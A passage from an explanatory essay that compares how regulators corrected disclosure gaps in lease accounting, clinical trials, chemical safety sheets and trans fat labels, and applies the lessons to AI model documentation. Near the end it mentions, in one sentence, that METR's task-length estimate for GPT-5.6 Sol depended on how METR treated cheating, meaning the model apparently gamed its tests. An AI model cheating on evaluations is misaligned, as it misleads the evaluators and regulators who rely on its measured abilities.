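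Some commitments also remain off the balance sheet, including leases of a year or less, service contracts and rents that vary with, for example, a shop's sales. Studies, mostly of American companies, have found that short leases and variable rents became more common after the change. IASB's *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026), a paper by the board's staff, argues that few companies would accept a more expensive lease just to improve their accounts. One credit-rating agency told the staff it had seen signs of greater use of variable rents, while another saw much less manipulation than under the old rules.

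Readers can also undo the correction. Some banks still check borrowers' debts by the old method, and companies supply the figures those banks want. Researchers examined the 2023 reports of 93 Spanish companies and found that 30 left leases out of their stated total "debt", while another 10 gave one figure with leases and one without.

### The four corrections side by side

The table adds clinical trials, where registration did what checklists could not.

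| Format | Trigger | Lever | Delay | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial reports | Few researchers used a voluntary public registry | Leading journals refused unregistered trials, and a law followed | 8 years from the law that created the registry (1997) to the journals' deadline (2005) | Articles that change the planned outcomes without disclosing it |
| Chemical safety sheets | Costly differences between countries, and sheets that were hard to use | A federal rule based on a UN system | 29 years from the first rule (1983) to the standard headings (2012) | Long sheets, and accuracy that few people check |
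| Trans fat on food labels | Growing evidence of harm to the heart | A federal rule, alongside local bans | 16 years from the law behind the label (1990) to the new line (2006) | Amounts under half a gram that count as zero |
| Leases in company accounts | The SEC's estimate and requests from investors | Accounting standards, which auditors apply | 14 years from the estimate (2005) to the new standards (2019) | Short leases, variable rents and service contracts |

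The delays are measured from different kinds of event, so they give only a rough idea of how long such a correction takes. In every case, though, the change came when an organisation that companies or researchers could not easily ignore made it compulsory. Voluntary versions existed for trials and chemicals, but many people didn't use them.

The new gaps mostly come from the exact wording of the rule, as with the half-gram threshold for trans fat. California's computing threshold gives AI developers a similar reason to stay just below it.

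Chemical companies supported a common format partly to avoid writing a different sheet for every country. AI developers now face separate documentation requirements in California, New York and the European Union, which could eventually give them the same motive.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the speed of change. Xylene was the same substance in 2012 as in 1983, so the new headings were still useful when they arrived. The systems that AI documentation describes went from smile detectors to agents that work for hours unsupervised in only eight years. If regulators had started correcting the model card when it came out in 2018 and taken the 14 years that the accounting boards took with leases, they would finish in 2032, and the result might already be six years out of date.

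There is also much less agreement on what to measure. Two laboratories that test the same biscuit for trans fat should get nearly the same answer, and a lease lists what the company has to pay. But METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. A regulator that made every developer report such a figure would have to choose a method, and could easily choose a poor one. It would have less trouble requiring plain facts, such as which other models produced the training data or when staff began using a model internally.
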